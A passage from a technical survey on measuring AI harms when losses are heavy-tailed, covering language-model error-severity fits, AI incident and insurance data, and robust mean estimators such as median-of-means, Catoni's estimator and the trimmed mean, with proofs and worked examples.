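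Wang also fitted five families of distributions to each model's scores. A stretched exponential, which thins out more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four, and a plain exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal was the best fit for any model. Since the scale ends at 4, Wang makes no claim about the far tail and uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean slower decay than an exponential over the eight non-zero scores.

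Wang's main claim is that models with nearly the same error rate can differ in b. Among the 210 pairs of models, Wang counts 31 with error rates within 5 percentage points and confidence intervals for b that do not overlap. The count rises to 85 with human scores, but the only human study the paper describes in detail covers 519 answers, so the count of 31 is better documented. In Wang's leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on about 59% of questions, but their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. The paper's own counts of severe errors make this example look much weaker.

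| Model | Error rate | Slope b | Errors of 2.5 or more, per million questions | Errors of 3 or more, per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59% | 0.66 | 11,028 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 59% | 1.12 | 18,291 | 4,260 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 55% | 1.12 | 11,797 | 3,012 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 0.98 | 101,730 | 62,742 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smaller slope and so supposedly the heavier tail, yet it made no more errors of severity 3 or above than Ministral-14B. The two slopes describe different parts of the scale because they were fitted above different thresholds. In Wang's full results, the fit for DeepSeek-V3.2 starts at a score of 0.5 and covers all 5,548 of its errors, while the fit for Ministral-14B starts at 2.5 and covers 231. The choice of threshold also reverses another of Wang's findings. Among models with a conventional "dense" architecture, larger ones appear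 to have heavier tails when each model gets its own threshold (a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and the slope, b). With a fixed threshold of 1.5 for all of them, the correlation is +0.84, so larger models appear to have lighter tails.

The counts support Wang's broader point better than the slopes do. Gemma-3-4B made fewer errors than Llama-4-Maverick but about 20 times as many severe ones, a difference the error rate doesn't show. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since the second judge often failed to return a score for the smaller models. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges also gave scores of 2.5 or higher to about five times as many answers as a human expert did. Wang's forecasts from b, which used errors on easy questions to predict severe errors on hard ones, were too low for 17 of the 21 models.

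Even perfectly reliable scores would not be costs. Suppose that each additional point of severity multiplies the cost of an error by a factor c. A tail with slope b in the scores then becomes a power law in cost, with tail index

α = b / log₁₀ c,

up to the cost of an error that scores 4. With b = 1, the index is 2.1 if each point triples the cost, 1 if it multiplies the cost by ten, and 0.5 if it multiplies it by a hundred. The same scores are thus consistent with a finite variance or an infinite mean, depending on an exchange rate that nobody has measured.

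### Insurance cases and incident records

Insurers do measure harm in money, but they have little AI claims data so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. But the most costly incidents seem to have become costlier. The paper's example for 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false claims in an AI search feature, which the company said had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families had begun to file wrongful-death suits.

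If both trends are real, the expected loss per use could rise or fall. If catastrophes in the audit example became 80% rarer but ten times as severe, their contribution to the expected loss would double, from 10 to 20.

The evidence for a thickening tail is weak, however. Trout and colleagues say their incident data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and they fit no loss distribution. They say only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control extreme risks. Several of them work for insurers or for a company that underwrites AI risk, so they have an interest in demand for such cover. A growing number of incidents would also raise the maximum loss without any change in the tail. At α = 1.1, four times as many incidents make the largest loss about 3.5 times as large. The step from a refund to tens of millions is much bigger than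 that, but nobody has shown that the refund was the costliest incident of 2022, and the later amounts are mostly claims in undecided lawsuits.

Public incident databases have broader coverage but lack consistent cost data. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how researchers use language models to read reports in the AI Incident Database and rate the severity of each incident for ten types of harm. To test the ratings, two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several of the language models matched or beat that figure when compared with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion, but that is a low bar. The update also notes that language models tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow band. This is especially harmful when estimating a tail because it hides the difference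 between a bad incident and an extreme one.

Incident databases are also selective, because serious harms attract reporters and lawyers while trivial ones go unrecorded. Suppose an incident's chance of being recorded is proportional to x^0.3, where x is its cost, so that a loss twice as large is 23% more likely to appear. Over the range where this holds, a true tail index of 1.4 would look like 1.1, making the tail seem heavier than it is. Confidential settlements make it seem lighter if they remove the largest losses. Either way, the records don't include the number of decisions that went well, so they can't be used to calculate how often a harm of a given size occurs per decision.

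### Borrowed tails

Some analysts fill the gap with loss distributions from elsewhere. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, calls these lookalike distributions and describes two ways to use them. In the first, the analyst takes a distribution that engineers have fitted to a similar process without AI, such as the picking times of warehouse robots. With a small probability ε, the model replaces a draw from this distribution with one from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts judge what ε and the heaviness of the tail should be, and the analyst revises both as data arrive. In the second, the analyst starts by assuming that the AI system behaves exactly like the process it replaces, then refits the distribution to the system's own data and tests whether it still fits.

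The first method produces a model much like the audit example, with ordinary errors plus a rare catastrophe. Its extreme losses depend entirely on the experts' two numbers. The second method starts from observed data, but a problem can take a long time to appear in those data. In the audit example, nine out of ten auditors would test their 10,000 decisions, find no catastrophe, and keep a model that leaves it out.

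Nagaraj and Lee (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, face the same shortage of data in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model the expected harm from an AI agent as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times how far the harm spreads. They describe their numbers as illustrative and calibration to real data as the central open problem. Theory cannot determine the tail index either. In the worked example of *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, the damage has a power-law tail only if the parameter that triggers it has one too, and that parameter's tail index is also unknown.

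The choice of comparison data can matter more than anything else in the model. Suppose catastrophes occur once in 100,000 decisions and each causes a loss of at least 1,000,000. With a tail index taken from the Danish fire claims, between 1.40 and 1.82, catastrophes add between 22 and 35 to the expected loss. With the index for cyber losses, 0.6 to 0.7, the expected loss is infinite.

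## Median-of-means

An auditor rarely has enough extreme losses to estimate the tail index precisely, so an estimator of the expected loss that doesn't require the index is useful. The simplest is median-of-means, which splits the n losses into k blocks of m losses each, averages each block, and reports the median of the k averages.

Suppose an auditor has twelve losses and splits them into three blocks of four.

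| Block | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 3, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 585, 0, 2 | 147 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 1 |

The sample average is 50, almost entirely because of one loss. The median of the block means 2, 147 and 1 is 2. If the extreme loss were 585,000, the sample average would be 48,751 and the median-of-means would still be 2. An extreme loss distorts only the mean of its own block, and the median does not depend on the size of that distortion as long as fewer than half the blocks are distorted. Here, a second extreme loss in another block would have distorted the median too. If a loss near 585 really occurs once in twelve decisions, the expected loss is close to 50, and the sample average is the better estimate.

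The median of all the losses would resist extremes even better than the median of block averages, but it doesn't estimate the expected loss. For Pareto losses with α = 1.1, the median is 1.9 and the expected loss is 11. Averages of large blocks lie closer to the expected loss than single losses do, so their median is also closer to it.

Several groups arrived at median-of-means separately. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, trace it to Nemirovsky and Yudin's 1983 work on stochastic optimization, to Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's 1986 work on sampling from large discrete structures, and to Alon, Matias and Szegedy's 1999 work on sketching, which summarises a long stream of data in little memory.

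### The guarantee when the variance is finite

The standard proof, which Lugosi and Mendelson give, has two steps. The first bounds the error of a single block's average. The average of m independent losses has standard deviation σ/√m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it differs from the expected loss by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4.

The second step counts the blocks that miss. If more than half of the block averages lie within 2σ/√m of the expected loss, their median does too. The median can therefore miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks do, although on average at most a quarter of them will. The blocks are independent, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the share of misses exceeds its expected value by 1/4 or more:

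e^(−2k(1/4)²) = e^(−k/8).

Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this probability at most δ. With m = n/k, and ignoring the rounding, the error 2σ/√m becomes

σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

Median-of-means has sub-Gaussian error for every distribution with a finite variance. With 10,000 losses, it uses 24 blocks of about 417 losses for a failure probability of δ = 0.05, and 111 blocks of about 90 for δ = 0.000001.

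Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound only at high confidence, and here each block mean needs just a 3/4 probability of falling within it. Taking the median raises the overall confidence, because the probability that at least half of the block means fall outside the bound decreases exponentially with the number of blocks.

The guarantee is about four times as wide as the one for normal data, σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n). Some of the extra width comes from the proof. If each of 24 blocks misses with probability exactly 1/4, the chance that 12 or more miss is about 0.7%, compared with the 5% bound from Hoeffding's inequality. Devroye and colleagues prove a version with only log(1/δ) blocks, rounded up, which is 3 at δ = 0.05. Its guaranteed error is about 15σ/√n, compared with about 10σ/√n for 24 blocks.

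### The guarantee when the variance is infinite

Suppose now that the variance may be infinite, but that v, the mean of |X − E[X]|^r, is finite for some moment order r between 1 and 2. Only the first step of the proof changes. Zhao (2026), in *Bilateral Trade Under Heavy-Tailed Valuations*, gives a short version. The von Bahr–Esseen inequality takes over the role of the rule that variances of independent quantities add up. It bounds the mean of |sum of m deviations|^r by 2mv. Dividing the sum by m gives a bound of 2v·m^(1−r) for the block average, and Markov's inequality then implies that a block misses by more than t with probability at most

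2v·m^(1−r)/t^r.

Setting this equal to 1/4 gives t = (8v)^(1/r) · m^(−(r−1)/r). The count of the blocks is the same as before, with the same k. Substituting m = n/(8 log(1/δ)) and again ignoring the rounding, the error is at most

8 · v^(1/r) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((r−1)/r).

At r = 2 this bound has the same form as the finite-variance result, with a constant of 8 instead of √32. For smaller r the error shrinks more slowly with n, so median-of-means does not fix the slow convergence of heavy-tailed averages. The error shrinks like n^(−1/3) at r = 1.5 and like n^(−0.08) at r = 1.09, which a Pareto loss with α = 1.1 allows.

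No other estimator can do so either. Devroye and colleagues and Lugosi and Mendelson both argue this by comparing two distributions that can produce identical samples. In both, X is 0 with probability 1 − p. Otherwise, X is c in the first and −c in the second, so their means are cp and −cp. A sample of n contains only zeros with probability δ when p is about log(1/δ)/n. An estimator given only zeros must return the same answer in both cases, and that answer is off by at least cp in one of them.

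It remains to express cp in terms of v. For small p, v is about c^r·p, so c is about (v/p)^(1/r), and

cp ≈ v^(1/r) · p^((r−1)/r) ≈ v^(1/r) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((r−1)/r).

This bound matches the error of median-of-means except for the constant. Losses are never negative, but replacing the second distribution with a loss that is always 0 still gives half the bound. If every observed loss is 0, nobody can tell whether the system never does harm or does great harm with probability p.

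### Comparison with the sample average

The sample average also has a guarantee when the variance is infinite. Applying the same two inequalities to the whole sample as one block gives an error bound of (2v/δ)^(1/r) · n^(−(r−1)/r). This bound shrinks with n at the same rate as the one for median-of-means, but it grows as a power of 1/δ rather than a power of log(1/δ). Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, use a two-valued distribution to show that the actual error can grow this way.

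The table lists the factor by which each guarantee multiplies σ/√n (for a finite variance) or v^(1/r)/n^(1/3) (for r = 1.5).

| δ | Median-of-means, finite variance | Sample average, finite variance | Median-of-means, r = 1.5 | Sample average, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 |
| 0.01 | 12.1 | 10 | 13.3 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 14.9 | 32 | 15.2 | 159 |
| 0.000001 | 21 | 1,000 | 19 | 15,900 |

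With a finite variance, median-of-means has a tighter guarantee than the sample average only when δ is below about 0.006. For a single quantity estimated at the usual 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the sample average has the better guarantee. At r = 1.5, the two guarantees cross at about δ = 0.05.

These are worst-case guarantees, and on well-behaved data the sample average is usually more accurate. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result of Minsker and Strawn that, for losses with a finite third moment, the errors of median-of-means approach a normal distribution with variance (π/2)σ²/n if k grows more slowly than √n. Median-of-means then needs about 57% more data to match the accuracy of the sample average.

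For losses there is a further reservation. Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, describe a result of Aminian's on non-negative quantities. A sample average of such quantities is exponentially unlikely to fall far below the true mean, even when the variance is infinite. With a finite variance, the expected loss exceeds the sample average by more than

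√(2 E[X²] log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at most δ. The large factors in the table's sample-average columns therefore come from overestimates, which occur when a huge loss lands in the sample. An auditor who worries only about reporting too little harm has no need of median-of-means for this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. In the audit example, it allows a shortfall of 77 at δ = 0.05, so it does not rule out the shortfall of 10 that occurs in nine audits out of ten.

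### Many quantities at once

Median-of-means is most useful when many estimates must be accurate at once. *Mean estimation*, a set of lecture slides by Lugosi, identifies this as the case where Chebyshev's bound is most damaging. Suppose an organisation estimates the expected losses of 1,000 models and wants all the estimates to hold at once with probability 95%. It is enough for each estimate to have a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, whether or not the models share the same test data.

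With a finite variance, the guaranteed error is then 141 times σ/√n for the sample average and about 18 times σ/√n for median-of-means with 80 blocks. Both errors shrink like 1/√n, so the sample average would need about 63 times as much data for an equally good guarantee. Going from one model to a thousand multiplies the guaranteed error by 32 for the sample average but only by 1.8 for median-of-means. For the 1.7 × 10^13 candidates in Catoni's example, the guaranteed error is about 33 times σ/√n for median-of-means and 19 million times σ/√n for the sample average.

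The same problem arises when a program learns by trial and error. Bubeck and colleagues study the multi-armed bandit, in which a program repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs. A common strategy is to estimate each option's average payoff, add an error margin, and pick the option with the highest total. The margins must hold in every round, so Bubeck and colleagues set δ = 1/t² in round t.

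If the program has tried an option 1,480 times by round 10,000, Chebyshev's margin for the option's sample average is 10,000σ/√1,480, or about 260σ, which is too wide to tell options apart. Median-of-means, with 148 blocks of 10, has a margin of about 0.6σ. With median-of-means, the program's total loss from choosing inferior options grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, as it does when payoffs have thin tails. For an earlier method that relied on the sample average, the guaranteed bound on this loss grew like a power of the number of rounds.

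### How many blocks

The number of blocks affects the error in two opposite ways. de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, express both in one formula. Consider the distribution of the average of one block of m losses, and take the two quantiles of it at

1/2 ± √(log(2/δ)/(2k)).

Except with probability δ, median-of-means misses the expected loss by no more than the farther of these two quantiles does.

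More blocks bring the two quantiles closer to the middle of the distribution. At δ = 0.05, 8 blocks give the 2nd and 98th percentiles, 24 blocks the 22nd and 78th, and 100 blocks the 36th and 64th. With 7 blocks or fewer the formula gives no guarantee, since the quantile levels would lie outside the range from 0 to 1. But for a fixed sample, more blocks also mean smaller ones, whose averages are more spread out and less well centred on the expected loss. This matters for losses because they are usually skewed. Most small blocks miss the rare large losses, so their averages are too low, and so is the median of those averages.

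The effect is mild for exponential losses with mean 1. The table gives the median of the distribution of block averages for a sample of 10,000.

| Blocks | Losses per block | Median of a block average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 417 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.967 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.693 |

The random error of median-of-means in such a sample is about 0.013. With 100 blocks, the bias is 0.003, which hardly matters, but with 1,000 blocks the bias is larger than the random error. With 10,000 blocks, median-of-means is just the median of the individual losses.

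Lugosi and Mendelson's survey shows that, if the third moment is finite, this bias adds a term proportional to ρk/(σ²n) to the error, where ρ is the mean of |X − E[X]|³. The term stays below the random error as long as k is at most about (σ³/ρ)·√n. With k of that size, the estimator is sub-Gaussian for a range of δ at once, so there is no need to choose δ in advance. For a Pareto loss with α of 3 or less, however, ρ is infinite and the rule gives no usable k.

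Devroye and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that the averages of blocks above a certain length fall on each side of the true mean at least a third of the time. Every distribution with a finite variance meets this requirement at some block length, but that length can be very large. In the audit example, a block would need more than 40,000 decisions, four times as many as the auditor has.

When losses have a Pareto tail with infinite variance, block averages, like any sample average, usually fall below the expected loss, however large the blocks are. At α = 1.1, about 91% of them do. The median of many such averages is therefore almost always too low. With 24 large blocks, the chance that at least half of the averages exceed the expected loss is less than one in a million. Median-of-means does remove the sample average's occasional large overestimates, and its guarantee still holds because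 it limits only the size of the error.

Corrupted records are a reason to use more blocks. If a logging fault or an attacker has altered 20 of the 10,000 records, at most 20 blocks are affected, and the formula of de Juan and Mazuelas requires more than 40 blocks. They prove that if the variance is finite, the corruption adds an error of order σ times the square root of the corrupted fraction, here about 0.045σ. Collecting more data with the same fraction of bad records does not reduce this error, and no estimator achieves a better order. For data with thin tails, estimators such as a trimmed mean do better than median-of-means.

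### What must be known beforehand

The auditor needs only δ, which sets the number of blocks, to compute the estimate. The calculation doesn't use σ, v or the moment order r, and the guarantee holds for whichever r the distribution allows. Bubeck and colleagues contrast this with the truncated mean, which drops losses above a threshold and needs a bound on the mean of |X|^r to set that threshold, and with Catoni's estimator, which needs a bound on the variance. In *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, van Parys and Zwart (2026) describe the choice as a trade-off between exact constants when the moments are known and the right order of error when they are not.

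Zhao's simulations suggest that median-of-means can perform well without information about the tail. A simulated broker learned over a million rounds to set prices between traders whose valuations had infinite variance. It estimated five coefficients by median-of-means, with 124 blocks for each. In four settings, its losses from bad prices were between 5% and 61% of those of a broker that used a truncated mean tuned to the tail. But the noise in these simulations was symmetric, so block averages fell above and below the mean equally often. Harms are skewed, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

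The auditor must also choose δ in advance, because changing δ changes the number of blocks and usually the estimate. Devroye and colleagues prove that no estimator can be sub-Gaussian for all values of δ at once when finite variance is the only assumption.

Unlike the estimate, the error bar σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) requires knowing σ, and its infinite-variance counterpart requires knowing both v and r. An auditor who estimates σ from a sample without a catastrophe gets about 1 instead of 3,160, and would report an error of at most 0.1 for an estimate that is wrong by 10.

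## Catoni's estimator and the trimmed mean

Median-of-means needs only the sample and δ, but its guaranteed error is about four times as large as the error for normal data. Catoni's estimator removes almost all of that excess if the auditor can also supply the standard deviation σ or an upper bound on it. It limits how much each loss can affect the estimate, without dividing the sample into blocks. The trimmed mean, a much older method, limits the extreme losses directly. It doesn't require σ, but its guarantee is weaker.

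### Limiting the pull of each loss

The sample average is the number y that solves

(X₁ − y) + … + (Xₙ − y) = 0.

Each loss pulls y towards itself with a strength equal to its distance from y, and the average is the point where the pulls cancel. Catoni's estimator is the number y that solves

ψ(λ(X₁ − y)) + … + ψ(λ(Xₙ − y)) = 0,

where λ is a positive number called the scale and

ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x of 0 or more,

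ψ(x) = −log(1 − x + x²/2) for negative x.

For small x, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so losses near the estimate count as they do in the sample average. For large x, ψ(x) grows only logarithmically.

| Distance from the estimate, in units of 1/λ | Pull in the sample average | Pull in Catoni's estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 8.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 17.7 |

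No formula gives y directly, but a computer can find it by bisection. Every term in the sum falls as y rises, and the sum is positive when y is the smallest loss and negative when y is the largest, so it crosses zero exactly once between them. The program evaluates the sum at the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats.

In the median-of-means example, eleven of the twelve losses are between 0 and 3 and the other is 585. With λ = 1/320, the sum is negative at 292.5, 146 and 73, and positive at 37, so the root lies between 37 and 73. Ten halvings in all narrow the interval to a width of 0.6, and the root is about 43, compared with a sample average of 50.

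### Why the logarithm works

The usual proof that an average is rarely far from the true mean starts from an exponential moment, the expected value of e^(λX). If this moment is finite and not too large, Markov's inequality shows that large errors are exponentially unlikely. For a loss with a power-law tail, this moment is infinite at every positive λ, because e^(λx) grows faster than the tail shrinks.

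Catoni's ψ avoids this because a logarithm cancels an exponential. For every x,

e^(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2.

The inequality e^(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 is an equality for positive x. For negative x it holds because (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4, which is at least 1. The mean of e^(ψ(λ(X − y))) is therefore finite whenever the variance of X is.

Lugosi and Mendelson give the rest of the proof. Let y lie a distance d above the expected loss. Then X − y has mean −d and mean square σ² + d², so the mean of e^(ψ(λ(X − y))) is at most

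1 − λd + λ²(σ² + d²)/2,

which is in turn at most the exponential of −λd + λ²(σ² + d²)/2. The losses are independent, so for the whole sum the exponent is n times as large. By Markov's inequality, except with probability δ, the sum at y is below

n(−λd + λ²(σ² + d²)/2) + log(1/δ).

If d is large enough to make this expression zero, the sum at y is negative, so the root lies below y and the estimate overshoots by less than d. The same argument in the other direction bounds the undershoot, so the two-sided guarantee holds with probability 1 − 2δ.

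### Setting the scale

The d² term is small when the sample is large. Without it, setting the expression to zero gives

d = λσ²/2 + log(1/δ)/(nλ).

The first part grows with λ, because a large λ weakens the pull of even moderately large losses and so biases the estimate. The second part shrinks with λ, because a small λ lets extreme losses pull almost at full strength. The two parts are equal, and their sum is smallest, at λ = √(2 log(1/δ)/n)/σ. With the d² term included, the best choice is slightly smaller, and the guarantee is an error below

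√(2σ² log(1/δ)/(n − 2 log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, for any n above 2 log(1/δ).

With 10,000 losses and a total failure probability of 0.05 (δ = 0.025 on each side), the error of Catoni's estimator is at most 2.7σ/√n, compared with 9.8σ/√n for median-of-means. With a total failure probability of one in a million, the bounds are 5.4σ/√n and 21σ/√n. Losses within a distance 1/λ keep at least 92% of the influence they would have in the sample mean. This distance is 37σ at the 0.05 failure probability and 19σ at one in a million.

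*On Catoni's M-Estimation* (Li and Wang, 2022) gives the same guarantee for N quantities at once, each with variance at most σ², except that log(N/δ) replaces log(1/δ). For 1,000 models and a total failure probability of 0.05, the error bound is 4.6 times σ/√n, compared with 18 times for median-of-means and 141 times for the sample average.

The weak point of Catoni's estimator is that λ depends on the auditor's value for σ. The twelve-loss example uses λ = 1/320, which the formula gives for σ = 160 and δ = 0.05 on each side. An auditor who believed that σ was 1 would use λ = 1/2 instead. The table shows the effect of this change, and the effect of making the largest loss a thousand times larger while λ stays the same.

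| Estimator | Largest loss 585 | Largest loss 585,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample average | 50 | 48,751 |
| Catoni's estimator with σ = 160 | 43 | 488 |
| Catoni's estimator with σ = 1 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Median-of-means with 3 blocks | 2 | 2 |

The assumed σ largely decides whether the estimator treats the loss of 585 as ordinary variation or as an outlier.

Small mistakes in σ loosen the error bound only slightly. If the auditor uses s in place of σ, then by the formula for d the bound grows by a factor of (s/σ + σ/s)/2, which is only 1.25 when s is half or twice the true value. But with 10,000 losses and a total failure probability of 0.05, if s is too small by a factor of more than about 37, the quadratic in d has no root and the proof gives no bound. An auditor who estimates σ from a sample without a catastrophe can easily underestimate it by that much.

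Lugosi and Mendelson describe two ways to estimate the expected loss without a good bound on σ. Catoni used Lepski's method, a general technique for choosing a tuning parameter from the data, and came close to the optimal error. Huber used median-of-means followed by Catoni's estimator, which gives the best constant if the auditor knows a bound on the ratio of σ to the expected loss. In the audit example that ratio is about 290.

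### The best possible constant

Apart from the small correction in the denominator, Catoni's guarantee is σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n), and no estimator can have a constant below √2 for small δ. Devroye and colleagues explain that this is because the distributions with variance σ² include the normal ones, and Catoni proved that no estimator has a better guarantee than the sample average for normal data. The average of n normal observations exceeds the true mean by more than z·σ/√n with probability δ, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For small δ, z is close to √(2 log(1/δ)).

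This argument determines the constant only as δ approaches zero. At δ = 0.025, z is 1.96 while √(2 log(1/δ)) is 2.72, so Catoni's guaranteed interval is 39% wider than the normal one. At δ = 0.0000005, it is 10% wider.

### Deriving the shape of ψ

Catoni proposed the logarithmic form of ψ and then showed that it works. van Parys and Zwart start from the guarantee and search for the best ψ. They fix an error margin Δ and look for the non-decreasing function ψ and the largest rate c for which the probability of overshooting by more than Δ, and likewise of undershooting, is at most e^(−cn). By the Markov argument, it is enough that for every distribution with mean zero and variance at most σ²,

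the mean of e^(ψ(X − Δ)) and the mean of e^(−ψ(X + Δ)) are both at most e^(−c).

These conditions are convex, so an average of two solutions is also a solution, and the standard tools of convex optimization apply. Lagrangian duality, which attaches a price to each constraint, reduces the search over all functions to a search over two numbers, one for the constraint on the mean and one for the constraint on the variance. The two numbers define an upper and a lower curve, each built from the logarithm of a quadratic. Any non-decreasing ψ that stays between the curves achieves the best rate, which is

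c = ½ log(1 + Δ²/σ²).

van Parys and Zwart then prove that no estimator of any kind can have a faster rate. Their proof uses two distributions with means Δ and −Δ. Both take only the values √(σ² + Δ²) and −√(σ² + Δ²), with the probabilities swapped, and they are so hard to tell apart that every estimator must sometimes confuse them.

The improvement over Catoni's estimator depends on the margin Δ. The table shows how many losses each analysis requires to keep the probability of overshooting by more than Δ below one in a million.

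| Margin Δ | Catoni's published bound | Exact rate of Catoni's estimator | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 56 | 49 | 40 |
| σ/10 | 2,791 | 2,784 | 2,777 |

The optimal ψ substantially reduces the sample size needed only when the margin of error is about as large as σ. For heavy-tailed harms, σ is often many times the expected loss, so an estimate with that margin is of little use. At useful margins, Catoni's original ψ is already close to the best possible.

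### When the variance is infinite

Suppose that only v, the mean of |X − E[X]|^r, is finite, for some r between 1 and 2. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Catoni's M-Estimator under Finite α-th Moment Assumption*, keep Catoni's equation but replace x²/2 in ψ by |x|^r/r. Then e^(ψ(x)) grows only like |x|^r, so its mean is finite even though the variance is not. They set

λ = ½ · (2r log(1/δ)/(nv))^(1/r).

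For large samples, the error is at most about

(2/r) · (2r)^((r−1)/r) · v^(1/r) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((r−1)/r)

with probability 1 − 2δ. It shrinks with n at the same rate as the error of median-of-means, but at r = 1.5 its constant is 1.92 instead of 8.

The guarantee also requires a minimum sample size, which is 24 log(1/δ) for r = 1.5 and v = 1. This minimum depends on the unit the auditor uses to measure losses, because the proof depends on finding the root within one unit of the expected loss. When v is large, switching to larger units can therefore lower the minimum without changing the estimate.

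Chen, Jin and colleagues compare their estimator's error bound with the error of the sample average. With r = 1.5, v = 1, 500 losses and δ = 0.001, their bound is 0.60. For the sample average, they construct a distribution on which it misses by about 6 or more with probability at least 0.002. At δ = 0.08, the comparison no longer favors their estimator, because their bound is 0.40 and the error they can prove for the sample average is only about 0.21. These are worst-case calculations, so they do not show how the two methods compare on typical data.

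The coefficient 1/r is not the best choice. According to van Parys and Zwart, Lee and colleagues (2020) and Bhatt and colleagues (2022) both use

C(r) = ((r − 1)/r)^(r/2) · ((2 − r)/(r − 1))^((2−r)/2)

instead, which is 0.44 at r = 1.5, compared with 0.67 for 1/r. A smaller coefficient gives a smaller error. But ψ has to fit between −log(1 − x + C|x|^r) and log(1 + x + C|x|^r), and C(r) is the smallest coefficient at which these two curves do not cross. The resulting error is

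L(r) · v^(1/r) · (log(1/δ)/n)^((r−1)/r)

for large samples, where L(r) rises from 1 near r = 1 to √2 at r = 2. At r = 1.5 it is 1.09.

For a total failure probability of 0.05 and r = 1.5, the guaranteed error is 1.7 times v^(1/r)/n^(1/3), compared with 11.5 times for median-of-means. Because the error falls so slowly with n, median-of-means would need about 300 times as much data for an equally good guarantee, but it does not require knowing r or v.

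Until 2026 nobody knew whether L(r) could be improved, because the best lower bound, from Devroye and colleagues, had a constant of 1. Van Parys and Zwart then proved that no estimator can have a constant below L(r) when n is large and δ is small. The hardest distributions to estimate take three values, −a, 0 and a. Nearly every observation is 0, and as n grows, a increases while the expected number of non-zero observations stays fixed. The statistician has to infer the sign of the mean from a few non-zero observations. Adding a to every value turns these into non-negative losses, so the limit applies to harms as well.

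van Parys and Zwart also cover tails for which the mean is finite but no moment of order above 1 is. An example is a loss that exceeds x with probability proportional to 1/(x (log x)³). If the auditor knows a bound on a slightly stronger moment, such as the mean of |X − E[X]| · log|X − E[X]|, the best possible error shrinks only like 1/log n. Halving it means squaring the sample size, from 10,000 to 100 million. If the auditor knows only that the mean of |X − E[X]| is at most B, no amount of data can guarantee an error below B/2.

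### The trimmed mean

The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the losses, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. Without the smallest and largest of the twelve losses, the average is 1.5. Statisticians have studied the method for decades, but Oliveira and Orenstein proved only recently that it has sub-Gaussian error for every distribution with a finite variance, if the dropped fraction is proportional to log(1/δ)/n.

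Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant that is easier to prove things about. It moves extreme losses to a limit instead of dropping them, and it uses separate data to set the limits:

1. Split the sample at random into two halves of n losses each.
2. Compute the fraction ε = 16 log(8/δ)/(3n).
3. Sort the first half. The lower limit is the loss at rank εn from the bottom, and the upper limit is the loss at rank εn from the top.
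4. In the second half, replace every loss above the upper limit by that limit and every loss below the lower limit by the lower one.
5. Average the second half.

With 10,000 losses and δ = 0.05, each half has 5,000 losses and εn is about 27. The 27th largest loss in the first half becomes the ceiling for the second. The error is then at most

9σ√(log(8/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ, provided that n exceeds (16/3) log(8/δ).

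The proof bounds two sources of error. The limits keep every adjusted loss within about σ√(2/ε) of the expected loss, so Bernstein's inequality, which applies to bounded quantities, gives a sub-Gaussian bound on the random error. The adjustment also shifts the mean. The upper limit lowers it by at most about σ√(2ε), since no more than a fraction 2ε of losses is likely to exceed that limit, and the variance σ² bounds how much so small a fraction can contribute to the mean. Because ε is of order log(1/δ)/n, this shift has the same order as the random error.

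For non-negative losses with a heavy right tail, the upper limit usually removes much more than the lower one adds, so the trimmed mean tends to be too low.

In terms of the whole sample of 10,000, the guaranteed error is 29 times σ/√10,000, about three times that of median-of-means. This is partly because only half the data is used for the average. But the trimmed mean doesn't require knowing σ, is simple to compute, and resists tampering, because an altered record in the second half can move the average by no more than the distance between the limits divided by n.

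### Why the auditor must choose δ first

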